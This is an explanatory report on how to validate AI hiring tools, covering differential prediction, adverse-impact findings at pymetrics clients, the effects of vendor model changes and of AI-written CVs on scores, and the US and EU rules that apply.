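A validity coefficient for all applicants together can hide a score that works for some of them and not for others. Researchers check for this, which they call differential prediction, by fitting one regression to everyone:

outcome = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × score × group

Group is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. The difference in slope, b₃, is how much more or less the outcome rises with each point of score in group B than in group A. The difference in intercept, b₂, is the gap in outcome between members of A and B who score zero. Researchers should subtract the pass mark from the scores first, so that b₂ is the gap at the pass mark. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, one prediction line fits both groups. The psychologist Anne Cleary proposed this standard in 1968, in a study of college admission tests.

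A model can select two groups at equal rates but predict performance less accurately for one of them. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 in each group, performance also has a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 60.

| | Equal selection, unequal prediction | Unequal selection, equal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, A / B | 60 / 60 | 60 / 55 |
| Share who pass, A / B | 50% / 50% | 50% / 31% |
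| B's pass rate divided by A's | 1.00 | .62 |
| Predicted performance, A | 50 + .3 × (score − 60) | 50 + .3 × (score − 60) |
| Predicted performance, B | 50 at every score | 50 + .3 × (score − 60) |
| Average performance of those who pass, A / B | 52.4 / 50.0 | 52.4 / 51.9 |
| Average performance of those who fail, A / B | 47.6 / 50.0 | 47.6 / 47.0 |

In the middle column, b₃ is −.3 and the score does not predict the outcome for group B. This could happen if speech recognition garbled the answers of people with a particular accent. An audit of pass rates would not detect this. A validity study that pooled two groups of equal size would report a correlation of .15, which is respectable for a tool of this kind but too high for group B and too low for the other group.

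In the right-hand column, a score of 65 predicts the same performance in both groups. But group B's average score is half a standard deviation lower than group A's, while its average performance is only .15 standard deviations lower. About 44% of group B would perform better than the average member of group A, but only 31% pass. Whenever one prediction line fits both groups and the spreads are equal, the gap in performance is r times the gap in scores, so a weakly predictive score excludes more of the lower-scoring group than their performance warrants. The Uniform Guidelines define unfairness as lower scores that are not matched by lower job performance, so a score can be unfair by that definition even if it meets Cleary's standard.

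A difference in intercepts is harder to interpret. Random error in the score alone can produce one, because a member of the lower-scoring group who gets a high score is more likely to have been lucky than a member of the other group with the same score. If the reliability of the score in the right-hand column were .60 and error-free scores predicted performance identically in both groups, group B would perform about 1 point worse than group A at any given observed score. Supervisors prejudiced against group B would produce the same pattern. If the employer had held group B to a higher standard when hiring, group B could instead perform better than group A at the same score.

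Testing for differential prediction also takes many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between correlations of .20 and .10, researchers need about 1,500 people in each group. Avery and colleagues had 799 people in total, too few to show whether the gap between ethnic groups in their results was real.

### Selection rates at 156 employers

The largest study of a commercial hiring tool in use covers only selection rates. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. A statistical model, not a language model, scored their play from 0 to 1, and the tool recommended applicants who scored at least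 .5.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. US agencies traditionally use the four-fifths rule to look for adverse impact, a substantially lower selection rate for one group. The rule flags a group whose rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the lowest ratio is .90, so the pooled data pass, as they did in an earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers.

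The results look different for individual positions. The researchers flagged a position if a group's ratio was below .80 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for testing hundreds of positions. By this standard, 10.6% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. These positions were popular, receiving 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants.

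Pooling results across jobs can hide such gaps because they can cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each kind of job. The tool recommends 70% of Black and 60% of White applicants for the warehouse jobs, and 30% and 50% for the finance jobs. Overall, it recommends 50% of Black and 55% of White applicants, a ratio of .91, but the ratio for finance jobs is .60.

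About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported it. They think their figures understate the problem. The figures probably do understate the number of positions affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality or of the models' validity, so the study can't show whether the scores predicted anything. In the flagged positions, the score could predict equally well for both groups, as in the right-hand column of the table above, or it could predict nothing for anyone. The score could also predict nothing in the 89% of positions without adverse impact against Black applicants, since choosing people by lottery produces equal selection rates.

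How pymetrics built its models gives some reason for doubt. For each client, it fitted a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. A model for bankers could do this well by learning how they differ from the general public, without learning anything about which bankers are good. Employers could help by supplying only their best staff as examples, but the model would still compare them with random people rather than with their weaker colleagues.

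The researchers also found 42 models in use at more than one company, so a model fitted to one firm's staff was screening another firm's applicants. Applicants' game results stayed on file for 330 days, so someone who played badly because of a headache would carry the same results into every application in that period. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than chance would produce. Nobody measured the models' validity, so it is unclear whether those people were poor candidates or were repeatedly rejected because of the same error.

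### When the vendor changes the model

Even a good local study goes out of date, because vendors replace models as new ones come out and may not tell the buyer. Scores can shift even if the ranking of applicants stays the same, and this changes how many pass. If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, 16% of applicants reach a pass mark of 70. A new model that rates everyone five points higher would raise that to 31%.

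A vendor can check whether a new model version changes the pass rate by having both versions score the same thousand recent applicants, then moving the pass mark until the rates match. It should also compare the rankings, but a high correlation between versions does not show that the validity result still holds. If the old scores correlated .30 with performance and the new scores correlate .90 with the old ones, the new scores' correlation with performance could mathematically be anywhere from −.15 to .69. A more plausible range is .23 to .31, which would reassure most employers, but the new version's validity would still not have been measured.

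The better check is to keep the transcripts and outcomes from the original validation study and run the new model on the same transcripts. This takes an afternoon instead of a year because the outcomes have already been collected. If the two versions' scores correlate .90, a sample of 300 people gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall in validity of about .07. With a separate sample for each version, 300 people would reveal only a much larger fall. Two things can make the new version look better than it is. It may have learned the outcomes in training, and if the employer used the old scores to hire people, range restriction will have weakened those scores' correlation with performance more than it weakened the new scores' correlation.

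Buyers can't tell whether a result applies to their model if they don't know which model they have. Manatal and Talenteria, for example, are recruitment platforms that rate CVs with AI. According to Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, Manatal describes its AI features as a beta version that may change, and it is unclear how far Talenteria relies on ChatGPT or on a model of its own.

Privacy International, a campaign group, tested both platforms in January and February 2026 and published the results in July. It created ten identical advertisements for a technologist and ten fictitious candidates with identical CVs, and had each candidate apply to one advertisement. It then had all ten apply to the same advertisement, and repeated both tests for a legal officer. Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether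 a candidate would be interviewed or rejected. When scores vary this much, a single re-test after an update can't distinguish a change in the model from ordinary variation.

### When applicants write with AI

In the same tests, Privacy International submitted CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job description. Both platforms scored these CVs higher than the human-written ones, even though the ChatGPT CVs did not name the candidate's employers or university. The test covered only two occupations. The ChatGPT CVs also repeated the wording of the advertisement, so their higher scores may have come from matching keywords rather than AI prose. The difference hardly matters to an employer, because applicants can now produce such a CV in seconds.

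The effect on validity depends on how many applicants use AI and what it does to their scores. Suppose a score correlates .20 with performance, and AI help raises an applicant's score by d standard deviations, whatever their ability. If a share q of applicants use it, the correlation becomes

.20 / √(1 + q(1 − q)d²)

If using AI raises an applicant's score by one standard deviation (d = 1) and half of applicants use it, the correlation falls only from .20 to .18. But 82% of the people in the top fifth will have used AI, so honest or less confident applicants lose out badly. Once everyone uses it, the boost cancels out and the correlation returns to .20.

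The correlation drops permanently if AI also removes real differences between applicants. It falls to .14, for example, if AI halves the differences between their original scores and adds random variation of the same size. This is probably a greater risk for a score of cover letter quality than for a score based on a list of past jobs, which applicants can't improve without lying.

Direct evidence on validity is scarce and mixed. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) gave randomly chosen job seekers on an online labour platform algorithmic help with the writing in their résumés. Those who got help were 8% more likely to be hired, and employers were no less satisfied with them, which suggests that poor writing had kept employers from recognising able people. Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, where employers valued applications tailored to the job before language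 models but not afterwards. In the study's simulation of a market where written applications carry no information, workers in the top fifth of ability are hired 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Neither study tested a model's scores, but the second is probably the better guide to cover letters today, because a language model can write the whole application, whereas the help in the first study corrected people's own writing.

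Older validity results need re-checking for this reason. The managers in Koenig and colleagues' study wrote their emails in 2010, and the applicants in Lira and colleagues' study wrote their essays in 2008–09. An employer can compute the coefficient separately for each year's applications, or compare written answers with a supervised exercise for a sample of applicants. If the correlation between the two has fallen from .50 to .20, the written answers have lost much of their information, and the employer will know this long before performance ratings arrive.

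### What professional standards and laws require

The professional standards below come closest to requiring the evidence described here, though none of them is law. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three US associations publish jointly, require evidence for each intended use of a score, and a check for differential prediction where there is reason to suspect it and the samples are large enough. SIOP's *Principles* allow employers to use evidence from similar jobs or meta-analyses if they can justify the comparison. SIOP's 2023 recommendations set the same expectations for AI-based assessments as for other tests, including accurate prediction of job performance or another relevant outcome.

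The Uniform Guidelines have had more legal weight, but they call for validation only where a selection procedure has adverse impact. They accept three kinds of evidence. Criterion-related evidence is a correlation with job performance, content evidence shows that the procedure represents important parts of the job, and construct evidence shows that it measures characteristics important for the job. An employer could therefore defend an interview scorer without outcome data by showing that the questions and scoring reflect the work. For criterion-related studies, the Guidelines list 34 items of essential documentation, including any statistical adjustments for unreliability or range restriction.

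The Guidelines are now being phased out. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026), a US Justice Department opinion, calls them unlawful. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans employment discrimination, and courts have long held that this includes practices that disproportionately exclude a group without good reason, even if the employer didn't intend it. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the threat of such claims pushes employers to make decisions by race. It would presume that tests are job-related and hold employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), takes the opposite view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that whether a screening device measures what the job requires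 is as relevant to algorithms as to paper tests.

According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to issue its final withdrawal of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. OPM, the US government's personnel office, has already removed the Guidelines from its own hiring rules but still requires selection procedures to be job-related.

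Withdrawing the Guidelines would not change Title VII. Rejected applicants could still sue, and employers would still have to show that a practice with adverse impact is job-related and consistent with business necessity, so they could still need their validation records. According to the National Law Review, employers would lose an accepted method of showing this, though courts might keep using the Guidelines' principles. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a case on disparate-impact liability is heading to the Supreme Court, with possible consequences for employment law.

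New York City's Local Law 144 requires no validity evidence. Employers that use automated hiring tools covered by the law must have an independent auditor compare selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and must publish a summary. Even a well-run audit would pass a tool like the one in the middle column of the table, which is useless for half of the applicants. City guidance also appears to let a vendor pool data from several employers, the method that made the pymetrics results look free of disparities. Bommasani and colleagues recommend separate figures for each position, and they cite research showing that the law has had little effect because employers can decide whether it covers them.

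The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems for recruiting and evaluating job applicants as high-risk. Providers must test these systems against metrics chosen in advance, use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and state each system's accuracy in its instructions. They carry out the required assessment themselves and must repeat it after a substantial modification, which could include a new model. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to as late as December 2027, so the date they apply may have changed.

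The Act does not specify what accuracy must be measured against, so a provider could report how often its scores match recruiters' ratings without collecting any data on outcomes. Buyers who want evidence about job performance will have to ask for it in the contract. They will also have to ask for notice of any change to the model or prompt, and for the validation study to be repeated after each change.
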